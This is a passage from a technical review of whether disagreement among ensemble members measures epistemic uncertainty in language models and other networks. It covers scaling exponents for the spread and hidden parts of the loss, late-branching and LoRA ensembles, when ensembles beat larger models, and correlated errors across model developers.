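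In Young's ensembles, by contrast, disagreement fell almost to zero while the true uncertainty stayed the same. Young argues that practical ensembles fall between this extreme and one where disagreement comes only from the random starting weights, as in the kernel limit. Even then, disagreement is somewhat informative, because it is greater for inputs that the training data constrain less.

Unjustified agreement also occurs in graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items by combining information from their neighbors. According to *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), separately trained graph networks converge to very similar predictions. When the test inputs differed from the training data, errors grew, but pooling the predictions improved the loss by less than 3%. On one dataset, a Gaussian-process model with much more epistemic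 uncertainty had a better loss than the pooled predictions.

Larger networks can disagree less because they are more accurate or because they make the same errors. Researchers have to measure how much reducible error remains, as well as disagreement, to distinguish these cases, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did for language models of different sizes.

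## How fast does disagreement shrink in language models, and what does it miss?

Disagreement among language models falls slowly as they get larger. In the public models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced it by only 24% to 37%. Disagreement also misses most of the loss that further learning could remove. In ensembles that differed only in their random seeds, it accounted for at most about 15% of this reducible loss on recent web text.

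### Splitting the reducible loss

Suppose several models predict the same text. Let L̄ be their average loss, L(pool) the loss of their pooled prediction, and E the irreducible loss. Subtracting and adding L(pool) gives

L̄ − E = [L̄ − L(pool)] + [L(pool) − E]

The left side is the average reducible loss of a single member. The first bracket is the spread, and the second is the hidden part, which comparing the members cannot reveal.

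This holds for any way of pooling, but the spread is easiest to interpret with geometric pooling. This method averages the members' log-probabilities instead of their probabilities, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

log q_pool(y) = mean of log q_s(y) − log Z

Here q_s is the prediction of member s, and Z is the sum of exp(mean of log q_s(y)) over all possible tokens y. Z is 1 when the members agree and smaller when they don't. The pooled loss is therefore lower than the average member's loss by exactly −log Z, whichever token comes next. This difference is the spread, and calculating it requires only the models' predictions.

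For example, suppose one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and another predicts (0.5, 0.5). Averaging their probabilities gives (0.7, 0.3), whose loss is lower than the members' average loss by 0.043 nats if the first outcome occurs and by 0.294 nats if the second does. Geometric pooling gives (0.75, 0.25), whose loss is 0.112 nats lower than the members' average whichever outcome occurs. The mutual information is 0.102 nats.

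Mutual information accurately estimates reducible error only under assumptions that are hard to believe for an ensemble of a few language models. Even without those assumptions, geometric spread is a lower bound on the members' average reducible loss in every context.

The split has a counterpart in regression, where the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean prediction plus the variance of their predictions. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives such splits for many losses, each with its own rule for pooling predictions. The rule for KL divergence is the normalized geometric mean.

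### The models and the test

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used four families of public models and trained a fifth themselves:

- **Pythia:** 14 to 405 million parameters, with six to ten runs at each size, all trained on 300 billion tokens.
- **DataDecide:** 7 million to 1.28 billion parameters, with three runs at each size. One series trained on C4 and another on Dolma, a mixture of web pages, books and code.
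- **Delphi:** 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters, with three runs at each of eleven sizes.
- **Qwen:** five pairs, each combining a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of similar size, up to 14.8 billion parameters.
- **Character models:** 0.86 to 170 million parameters, usually with three runs per setting. These predict single bytes instead of tokens.

They tested the models on 96 passages from web pages collected in August 2026, which reduces the chance that a model had seen the text in training. Since a small ensemble shows only part of the variation among possible runs, they multiplied its spread by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of members. This doubles the spread of a two-member ensemble.

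Most of the Pythia runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a set of 45 new models trained with different starting weights and data orders. At the largest size, the runs with seeds 3 and 4 had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that these two models' predictions were also much further from those of the other seeds.

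Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded any Pythia run whose loss was more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median for its size. This removed two of the ten runs at the largest size and four of the ten at the smallest. In a check on pairs of models, the filter lowered the estimated exponent for how fast disagreement falls with size from 0.169 to 0.138. Training can also produce unusually bad runs, so the filtered ensembles describe only the variation among successful ones.

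### Disagreement falls more slowly than the hidden error

The spread roughly follows a power law, P^−γ, where P is the number of parameters. The hidden part falls faster in every family:

| Models | Spread exponent γ | Hidden-part exponent | Spread removed by 10 times the parameters | Hidden part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.138 | 0.285 | 27% | 48% |
| DataDecide, C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 31% | 43% |
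| DataDecide, Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen | 0.118 | 0.276 | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 37% | 53% |
| Character models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 17% | 32% |

Halving the spread takes 2^(1/γ) times as many parameters, which is 32 times for Delphi, about 350 times for Qwen and nearly 4,700 times for the character models. These rates depend little on how disagreement is measured. For Delphi, the exponent is 0.194 with mutual information and 0.205 with the spread from averaging probabilities.

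The exponents are less steady across model sizes than the table suggests. In the C4 series of DataDecide, the spread didn't fall between 7 and 29 million parameters, so the fit leaves out the smallest models. Fitting only the three largest Pythia sizes raises Pythia's exponent from 0.138 to 0.200. In Delphi, the spread fell with an exponent of about 0.24 between 447 million and 3.4 billion parameters, but only 0.15 between 3.4 billion and 9.7 billion.

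The larger DataDecide and Delphi models also trained on more text, so these families do not isolate the effect of size. The Qwen pairs differ in training data and methods as well as random seed, so their disagreement is not a sample of what repeated training would produce, and the S/(S − 1) correction is only a rough adjustment for them.

### How much stays hidden?

Since the hidden part falls faster, the spread makes up a growing share of the reducible loss. How fast this share grows depends on the assumed irreducible loss. These are the shares for the smallest and largest Delphi models, calculated from their measured losses and spreads:

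| Assumed irreducible loss (nats per byte) | Share visible at 447 million parameters | At 9.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The highest floor is the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a much stronger model, on the same text. The true floor should be no higher, and a lower floor only makes the visible share smaller. The finding that most of the reducible loss is hidden is therefore much firmer than the finding that the visible share is growing. The Delphi trend would reverse if the floor were below about 0.20, and the thresholds for the other public families are between 0.14 and 0.20. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider floors that low implausible because such floors fit the measured losses worse, but that judgment assumes their formula for the losses is right.

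They also tried two formulas for the losses. One makes the total reducible loss a power law, and the other makes the hidden part a power law and adds the spread to it. Both predict the losses of left-out models about equally well. The first cannot hold at every scale, because the visible share would eventually exceed 100%, but the choice matters little at realistic sizes. For Delphi at a trillion parameters, using the middle floor, the first formula gives a visible share of about 21% and the second 20%. Across all the families, the second formula gives between 13% and 33%, so most of the reducible loss would still be hidden.

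Ravanbakhsh and colleagues loosely equate the hidden part of the loss with the networks' limited capacity. But models trained the same way on the same limited data can also share errors that a network of their size could have avoided. The split cannot separate these causes, so it does not show how much of the hidden loss would require a larger model to remove.

Models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

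Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after accounting for developer and, where known, architecture. This does not necessarily contradict a growing visible share, because spread depends on all the probabilities a model gives, while their comparison used only the chosen answers on questions both models got wrong. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce their trend. Good models would agree on the right answer to a mislabelled question and both be marked wrong, and such questions make up more of the remaining errors as models improve.

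### More training data and longer contexts

In the character models, disagreement changed surprisingly little once training passed about 25 bytes per parameter (roughly five ordinary tokens), although training continued to as many as 400. Loss falls with more data, so if disagreement hardly changes, most of the improvement must come from reducing error that disagreement doesn't measure. In Bayesian linear regression, by contrast, disagreement falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

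Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used their own models here because the public models' learning rate changes during training, which affects how much models disagree. They lowered the learning rate at the end of each measured run so that runs with more and less data were comparable.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the average KL divergence between Pythia models trained with different seeds, throughout training. The models first grew more alike as they learned how common each token is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000 of 143,000, they rapidly grew apart as they began to use the context, even though their loss was still falling. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they started.

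At the 256th step, the models agreed because they had all failed to learn the same things. Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around the 1,000th step, when the models were probably all giving the same wrong default answers. It then settled near 0.5, even though models of the same size ended with similar accuracy.

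The late convergence may partly reflect the falling learning rate. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3, one of the two abnormal runs, in their ensemble of the largest models. That probably made those models look less alike than normal runs would, so the effect of size may be stronger than they measured.

Longer contexts also do little to reduce the spread beyond the first few dozen tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the same book passages with different amounts of preceding text, up to 32,768 tokens for the Qwen pairs. The spread dropped sharply over the first tokens and then stayed nearly flat, except in the models trained on C4, where it rose slightly.

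### Hard tokens and missing skills

Disagreement shrinks most slowly on tokens that are hard to predict. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted the test tokens into six groups by the predictive entropy of another model, OLMo-7B. In Pythia, disagreement fell quickly with model size on the easiest tokens and much more slowly on the hardest, so the hardest tokens made up a growing share of the total. This may explain why the overall exponent is so small. It would also make the curve flatten as models grow, which fits the last step in Delphi but not DataDecide and Pythia, where the curve is flattest among the smallest models.

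Similarly, Fehlauer and colleagues found that models' predictions converged for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the", but stayed further apart for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare tokens, the models disagreed more at the end of training than before it began.

Spread is also higher on specialized material than on web text, sometimes several times higher. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested chess games, folk tunes in a text notation, chemical formulas written as strings, and proofs in the programming language Lean. The spread still fell roughly as a power law, but with a different slope for each kind of text.

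Averages can hide much sharper differences between models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten Pythia runs per size on continuing a repeated sequence. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned the task. At smaller sizes, some runs learned it at different points in training and others never did.

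In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found the same split in a larger sample. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds, then trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. One group scored near 0% because they had not learned the answer format, and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The losses also formed two clusters, so the split was not just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format.

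An ensemble of three can easily miss such a split. If one run in five fails to learn a skill, there is about a 50% chance that all three runs will learn it, and their predictions will then not show that failure was possible. Ten or more runs at larger sizes would help. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 architecture, trained from scratch with the same recipe, but their checkpoints were not public when van der Wal and colleagues wrote.

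### Can disagreement locate the errors?

Disagreement could be useful even if it misses most of the error, provided it is highest where the error is greatest. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the reducible loss in individual contexts as the average KL divergence from a stronger reference model to the ensemble members, using references such as Qwen2.5-72B for the Qwen pairs and MPT-30B for Pythia.

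They then predicted this quantity from the ensemble's spread and from a single model's predictive entropy. The table gives the share of the variance each explained at the largest size tested, on 1,280 contexts per family:

| Models | Spread | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 |
| Qwen | 0.536 | 0.096 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 |

Spread predicted the estimated error better than entropy did in the larger public models, but entropy was the better predictor in the character models at every size. A plausible reason is that much of a very small model's entropy comes from ignorance, while more of a large model's comes from inherently unpredictable text. The contexts were also ranked by each score, and the rankings were compared with the estimated error. This is an easier task, because a score can order contexts correctly without predicting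 the size of the error.

These results probably make the spread look like a better measure of error than it is. The identity holds for any reference distribution, so the spread is always one of the two terms in the estimated error, even if the reference is poor. The reference models also make mistakes, and any error that Qwen2.5-72B shares with the smaller models counts as zero. If Qwen2.5-72B also resembles the Qwen2.5 member of a pair more than the Qwen3 member, part of the estimated error is the difference between the two generations, which the spread also measures. This may be why Qwen has the highest score.

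### Ensembles that share their training

Training several language models from scratch is expensive, so a cheaper approach is to train one model for a while, copy it, and continue training the copies on the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this late branching with their character models. If b is the amount of training before the split and T the total, the share of the spread lost, compared with fully separate training, is approximately

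0.857 (b/T)^0.445

For a pair of models that branch halfway through training, the formula gives a loss of 0.857 × 0.5^0.445 = 0.63, or 63% of the spread, while sharing the first half saves only a quarter of the compute needed to train the pair. Sharing even the first tenth of training loses 31%. The formula gives a loss of 82% for branching with a tenth of the training left, but this is an extrapolation, since the latest split tested came after 62.5% of the training. The formula must also fail near the end of training, because copies with no further training are identical and lose all of the spread, but it gives a loss of only 86% for them.

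The formula doesn't include model size, which seems to matter. At the latest split, the models with 2.7 million parameters kept 25% of the spread and those with 170 million kept 38%. If this trend continues, large models will lose less diversity from late branching than the formula predicts. Each size had only one parent model and one independent model for comparison, so the trend is uncertain.

Rewarding the copies for disagreeing did not solve the problem. In a test at four sizes, the strongest reward made the spread 2.3 to 2.7 times as large, but nearly all of the increase came from making the copies worse, as their average loss rose by 93% to 106% of the added spread.

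Members of a LoRA ensemble share even more of their weights, because they differ only in their adapters. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) proposed these ensembles in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* because keeping even five large language models in memory is often impossible. They report consistent gains in accuracy and in the quality of uncertainty estimates.

In the character models, however, pairs of LoRA adapters had only a quarter to a half of the spread of copies that branched at the same point and had all their weights trained. They had 9% to 18% of the spread of independent models, depending on model size and adapter size. Their pooled prediction was also worse than that of a single full copy. Some of the gap may come from the training set-up, because the adapters used a different optimizer from the full copies, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues chose its learning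 rate using only one of the smaller models.

*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion with ensembles of eight members on HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesion images. Accuracy and calibration improved as the adapters became more varied, up to a point. The two results are compatible because *LoRA-Ensemble* compared its adapters with other ways of fine-tuning a shared network, not with separately pretrained networks. Adapters can capture uncertainty about a new task while missing uncertainty about what the shared network learned earlier.

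The same concern applies to methods that sample around one trained solution, such as the Laplace approximation, and to methods that collect weights from the end of a training run. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that image classifiers sampled around one solution had a worse trade-off between accuracy and diversity than classifiers trained separately, and that the gap was larger for harder problems and more powerful networks.

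The flat uncertainty curves that Rosso and colleagues found for Phi-2 are also limited evidence, because they reflect only variation near one pretrained solution. Separately pretrained models could have disagreed much more, and an ensemble of them would still have missed the errors they shared.

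## Do ensembles lose their value as single models grow?

Combining the predictions of an ensemble gives a lower loss than its members have on average, and the reduction equals the spread of their predictions. A larger model lowers the loss by learning things that the smaller one missed. Which helps more depends largely on the amount of training data. Most language-model ensembles tested so far have done worse than a single larger model on the same budget when data was plentiful, but ensembles have done clearly better when it was scarce.

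### One larger network with the same gains

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether an ensemble offers anything that a better single network does not. They collected 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet that other researchers had trained. They also trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five random seeds each, and combined the networks into ensembles of four.

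In one comparison, Abe and colleagues tested an ensemble of four ResNet-18s against a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4. The two had nearly the same Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. It was about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. Abe and colleagues also calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18 for every image. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

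Averaging the members' predictions improves the Brier score by the variance of those predictions, which measures how much the members disagree. Abe and colleagues conclude that this variance estimates how much a larger network would improve the prediction.

The correlation between the ensemble's and the wide network's improvements is weak evidence by itself, because both are measured from the same ResNet-18 score. Any better predictor will tend to gain most on the images where the ResNet-18 did badly. Even if the three models' scores were unrelated and equally variable, the two improvements would have a correlation of 0.5. The control comparisons are more convincing, because the ensemble and the wide network were about as similar to each other as two ensembles with matched performance, or two single networks.

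Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between ensemble members helps flag unfamiliar images, beyond each member's own uncertainty. Ensembles did disagree more on shifted images overall. But when the comparison was limited to images on which individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and shifted images. In a separate test, exact Bayesian inference did give more variance on shifted inputs, even with uncertainty matched in this way.

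A single network's accuracy on the original test images closely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones. The same relationship held for ensembles, so they were not unusually robust. The result was similar for log loss and Brier score, and for ensembles that mixed architectures.

The comparison with WideResNet-18-4 matches the models on performance but not on size. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) describes that network as four times as wide as a ResNet-18, which would give it roughly 16 times as many weights, while the ensemble has only four times as many. Abe and colleagues accept that matching an ensemble with one network can be difficult, and still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve predictions.

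### Ensembles of random-feature models

Dern and colleagues give a theoretical reason why averaging and widening might have the same effect. They study the model

f(x) = (1/√M) Σ θₘ φ(ωₘ, x)

where the random numbers ωₘ define M features that never change, and training adjusts only the weights θₘ. This is like a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights learn. The model has more features than training examples, and training finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

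Their argument has three steps:

1. As M grows, the randomness of the features averages out and the model approaches a fixed function, k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y. Here y holds the training labels, K holds the average product of the features at each pair of training inputs, and k(x) holds the same averages between x and the training inputs.
2. With finite M, one can split the features at a new input into a linear combination of the features at the training inputs and a remainder uncorrelated with them. The linear combination gives exactly the infinitely wide model's prediction, and the remainder adds a random error.
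3. If this error averages to zero over random draws of the features, an infinite ensemble of finite models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

Earlier proofs assumed Gaussian features, which make the remainder independent of the training features, so the last step follows immediately. Dern and colleagues state the result under much weaker assumptions, namely that the features do not have very heavy tails and that their values at different training inputs are linearly independent.

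A small example shows that the equality can't be exact in general. Take one training example with the label 1. Let each feature equal ω at the training input and ω³ at the test input, where ω is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The infinitely wide model predicts 8.5/2.5 = 3.4, the average of ω⁴ divided by the average of ω². An infinite ensemble of models predicts 2.95 if each model has two features and 3.34 if each has ten. The predictions differ because the remainder, ω³ − 3.4ω, is uncorrelated with the training feature but still determined by it, so its average effect isn't zero.

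The gap in this example shrinks roughly as 1/M, so the theorem still looks like a good approximation for wide models. In an experiment with ReLU features, the average of 10,000 finite models was visually indistinguishable from an infinitely wide model. A small amount of weight decay also changes little, because the difference it creates grows at most in proportion to its strength.

The theory predicts that an ensemble of S models with M features each will do about as well as one model with SM features, because the variance of one model's predictions falls roughly as 1/M and averaging S models divides it by S. Dern and colleagues found nearly identical test errors for the two, both with random features and with ordinary networks trained on 12,000 housing records.

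Since the ensemble's average is close to the infinitely wide model, the variance among members measures how far a typical member is from that model. Dern and colleagues therefore interpret this variance as the expected change in a member's predictions from added capacity. The ensemble variance is also proportional to a Bayesian posterior variance when the features are Gaussian, but the two variances differed substantially across inputs with ReLU features, and Dern and colleagues warn against relying on ensemble variance in safety-critical settings.

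This dispute is partly about definitions. Dern and colleagues take epistemic uncertainty to be the part that more data would remove. If it also includes the part that a better model would remove, any uncertainty that added capacity removes is epistemic too. A more serious limitation is that the infinitely wide model can itself be wrong, and the variance doesn't measure its errors. Widening also helps unusually little in this theory, because the features never adapt to the data. Vyas and colleagues found that wider trained networks can learn better features and so remove errors that all the narrow ones share.

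### Splitting a fixed number of parameters

In an earlier study, *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020) found that ensembles had an advantage over single networks of equal size. They trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at many widths, and tuned the regularization for each width. They also rescaled the confidence of the predictions before comparing log losses, since large networks tend to be overconfident.

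They first derived how the loss should fall as an ensemble gains members. If the members' probabilities for the correct label have mean μ and variance σ², the expected loss of S pooled members is approximately

−log μ + σ²/(2μ²S)

With μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.2, an infinite ensemble has a loss of 0.223 nats. A single network's loss is about 0.031 nats higher, while an ensemble of ten is only 0.003 nats higher. The measured losses followed power laws in S with exponents slightly above −1, and the pattern was regular enough that six trained networks could be used to predict the loss of large ensembles.

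Lobacheva and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of parameters, several medium-sized networks often had a lower loss than one large network, even when that total was below the standard size of the architecture. But the largest networks gained less from ensembling, and the estimated loss of an infinite ensemble eventually rose as its members grew. They suspect that the large networks needed more regularization, and also mention the lower diversity of wide networks as a possible cause.

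### When does an ensemble beat a larger model?

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive a general condition. Since pooling saves exactly the spread, an ensemble whose members have an average loss of L̄ beats a larger model with loss L(big) when

spread > L̄ − L(big)

To find out at what size this happens, they combine two scaling laws. The Chinchilla formula, with equal exponents for simplicity, gives a single model a reducible loss of a/P^α + b/n^α. The spread of S models is c(1 − 1/S)/P^γ. Now compare S models of size P with one model of size SP trained on the same data. The data terms cancel, and the ensemble wins when

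c(1 − 1/S) P^−γ > a(1 − S^−α) P^−α

or equivalently when

P^(α−γ) > a(1 − S^−α) / [c(1 − 1/S)]

The right side doesn't depend on P. If the spread decays more slowly than the loss, γ is smaller than α, so the left side grows without limit as P increases and eventually exceeds the right side. This happens because the gain from a larger model shrinks faster than the spread does.

Some of the compute for a single model can also go toward training on more data. Training compute is roughly proportional to P × n, so a model with √S times the parameters and √S times the data takes as much compute to train as the whole ensemble. This lowers both terms of the single model's loss, which moves the crossover to a larger size.

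The condition can also be written in terms of the visible share, which is the fraction of the reducible loss that the spread accounts for. When parameters and data are optimally balanced, the two terms of the reducible loss are equal, and a pair beats a single model with the same total training compute if half the visible share exceeds 1 − 2^(−α/2). With α = 0.3, the visible share must be above about 20%. It was between 9% and 14% for the largest Delphi models, so by this rule a pair of them would still do worse than the single model.

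The predicted crossover size is very sensitive to the exponents. For example, suppose that at 1 billion parameters the gain from a larger model is 2.4 times the spread. The crossover then comes at about 840 billion parameters per member if α exceeds γ by 0.13, but at about 6.3 trillion if the difference is 0.10.

When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles with single models on equal budgets, most of the ensembles still lost, although the gap generally narrowed with size. The losses of their character models, all trained on the same 8.5 billion bytes, show how slowly it narrows:

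| Ensemble | Pooled loss (nats per byte) | Larger model | Its loss | Share of the larger model's gain that the ensemble achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models of 6.5 million parameters | 0.918 | 21.4 million | 0.859 | 29% |
| Three models of 50.7 million parameters | 0.795 | 170.3 million | 0.764 | 36% |

The larger models in the table have 11% to 12% more parameters than the three ensemble members combined. The losses of the 50.7-million-parameter models are interpolated.

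The projected crossovers are far above the model sizes tested. With the same training data, a pair of Pythia models would start to outperform a single model at between 2.9 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion parameters per member, depending on the assumed irreducible loss. For DataDecide models trained on C4, with training compute held equal, the range is 20 billion to 750 billion. The two ranges are not directly comparable because the families balance data and parameters differently.

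One DataDecide pair did beat a larger single model. The pair's members have 371 million parameters each, and their pooled loss was 0.5594 nats per byte, compared with 0.5650 for a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. But a 598-million-parameter model tied with the pair at nearly the same training compute because it was trained on more data. All of these were checkpoints from unfinished learning-rate schedules, so fully trained models might compare differently.

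Ensembles also did better in many of the comparisons on specialized material such as chess games and formal proofs, where the spread is higher. So whether an ensemble is worth the compute can depend on the material as well as model size.

### When data are scarce

The best evidence for ensembles comes from Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They limited training to 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computation. With standard settings, making more passes through the text or adding parameters eventually raised the loss, because the models overfitted. With weight decay up to about 30 times the usual strength, the loss fell smoothly with size:

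L = 3.43 + 0.05/P^1.02

where P is in billions of parameters. They then fitted similar curves for ensembles, with these estimated limits in nats per token:

| Method | Estimated best loss |
|---|---|
| One model with standard settings | 3.75 |
| One ever-larger model with strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
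| Ever more and ever-larger models | 3.17 |

These limits are extrapolations from four model sizes and small ensembles. But an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models had a measured loss of 3.32, below the estimated limit for a single model. The members need to be large enough, because the limit for ensembles of 150-million-parameter models was above 3.43.

The settings that worked best for large ensembles made each member worse on its own. Members were trained with more passes through the data and less weight decay than the best single model, so they overfitted more. Pooling their predictions removes the part of the overfitting that differs between members.

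The crossover condition explains why ensembles do so well here. A single model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57. Making it infinitely large would remove 0.14 nats, while pooling infinitely many copies would remove 0.23. The fits put the loss with unlimited data at about 1.9, so those 0.23 nats are only about 14% of the reducible loss. Ensembling leaves most of the reducible loss in place, but it still beats a larger model because adding parameters would remove so little.

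A model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens has less than one token per parameter, compared with 20 under the Chinchilla rule. Lobacheva and colleagues also used small datasets, and their networks had millions of weights, which may be why splitting the parameters among several networks worked so well there. The DataDecide and Pythia models were trained on much more data, so a larger model could still learn a lot from it. Abe and colleagues show that some larger network can match an ensemble, but the ensemble may still need less compute.

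Scarce data may become normal for language models. Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining computation grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%. Even then, developers might not keep the ensembles they train. Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an eight-member ensemble. Its loss was 3.36, which preserved 83% of the ensemble's improvement, but a single model has no members whose disagreement can be measured.

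### Do models from different developers supply the missing diversity?

Models from different companies might share fewer errors than networks that differ only in their random seeds, which have the same architecture and training data. Results from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues offer some support for this, although both models in each of their pairs come from the same company. Their Qwen pairs, which combine two generations of models, have the highest projected visible share at a trillion parameters, 33% compared with at most about 20% for the other families.

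Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers, even when the models come from different companies. Their measure counts only questions that both models answered wrongly, because otherwise two good models would seem similar just because both are usually right.

Their regressions also compare the possible causes. On the leaderboard with 71 models, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2 percentage points, while raising both models' accuracy from average to one standard deviation above it raised agreement by about 13 points. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by 7 points, a shared architecture by 8, and the same increase in accuracy by 5. Choosing models from different companies therefore reduces this agreement, but it does not remove the similarity that comes with higher accuracy.

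Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different correction. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that two models choose the same option if each picks one at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is the agreement two independent models would have if they put the same average probability on the correct option and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. For example, suppose two fully confident models agree on 80% of four-option questions. If each is 80% accurate, the expected agreement is 65% and κ is 0.42. If each is 50% accurate, the expected agreement is 33% and κ is 0.70.

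One study divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

However, the measure does not isolate shared mistakes. Suppose two models both answer the easy half of a test correctly and always choose different wrong answers on the hard half. Their κ is 0.25, although they never make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Kim, Garg and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong.

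Another experiment by Goel and colleagues shows that a weaker model can add little to a stronger one. They trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers from models of 1 to 3 billion, across 15 language tasks. If trained on the correct answers instead, the stronger models would reach an estimated 86.3% accuracy. Also counting the questions that only the weaker models got right would raise this to 89.2%. The weaker models were 79.2% accurate overall but corrected only about a fifth of the stronger models' errors, compared with about four-fifths if the errors had been independent.

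Models' forecasting errors are also correlated, though less strongly than the main figure in Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests. Spiro asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to predict the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. If the errors have equal variances, three forecasts with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro concludes that the models act as a single oracle with noise.

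This measure doesn't correct for accuracy or for the outcome, which is part of both errors. If two forecasters each toss their own coin to choose between 30% and 70%, on questions where half the answers are yes, their forecasts are independent. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are too high when the answer is no and too low when it is yes. A correlation of 0.77 can therefore occur even when the forecasts are quite different. Spiro compares it with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures probably come from a different kind of question.

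The Brier scores better show how much combining the models helps. On these questions the models scored 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182. Together with the models' average biases and the correlations, these scores imply that the mean of the three forecasts would score about 0.150. That is 15% better than the models' average score and 7% better than the best model's, but still much worse than the Metaculus community's score of 0.084.

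## Does uncertainty stay high on inputs unlike the training data?

Disagreement among networks usually rises on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't have to. The training data contain no information about those inputs, so disagreement there depends on the architecture, the prior and the training method. Networks that extrapolate in the same way will agree even if they are wrong.

### Early evidence for the hoped-for pattern

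Users want low uncertainty on familiar inputs and high uncertainty on unfamiliar ones. Kendall and Gal reported this pattern in 2017. They trained one network to estimate distances in outdoor photographs (Make3D, 400 training images) and another to label every pixel of road scenes (CamVid, 367 training images), then ran both on indoor photographs from NYUv2. Their epistemic score was the variance across 50 dropout samples. Their aleatoric score was a variance for the distance network and an entropy for the labeling network.

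| Task and share of training images used | Aleatoric, familiar | Aleatoric, indoor | Epistemic, familiar | Epistemic, indoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, a quarter | 0.506 | 0.388 | 7.73 | 15.0 |
| Distance, half | 0.521 | – | 4.38 | – |
| Distance, all | 0.485 | 0.461 | 2.78 | 4.87 |
| Labels, a quarter | 0.106 | 0.247 | 1.96 | 10.9 |
| Labels, half | 0.156 | – | 1.66 | – |
| Labels, all | 0.111 | 0.264 | 1.36 | 11.8 |

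(The epistemic scores for labels are in thousandths.)

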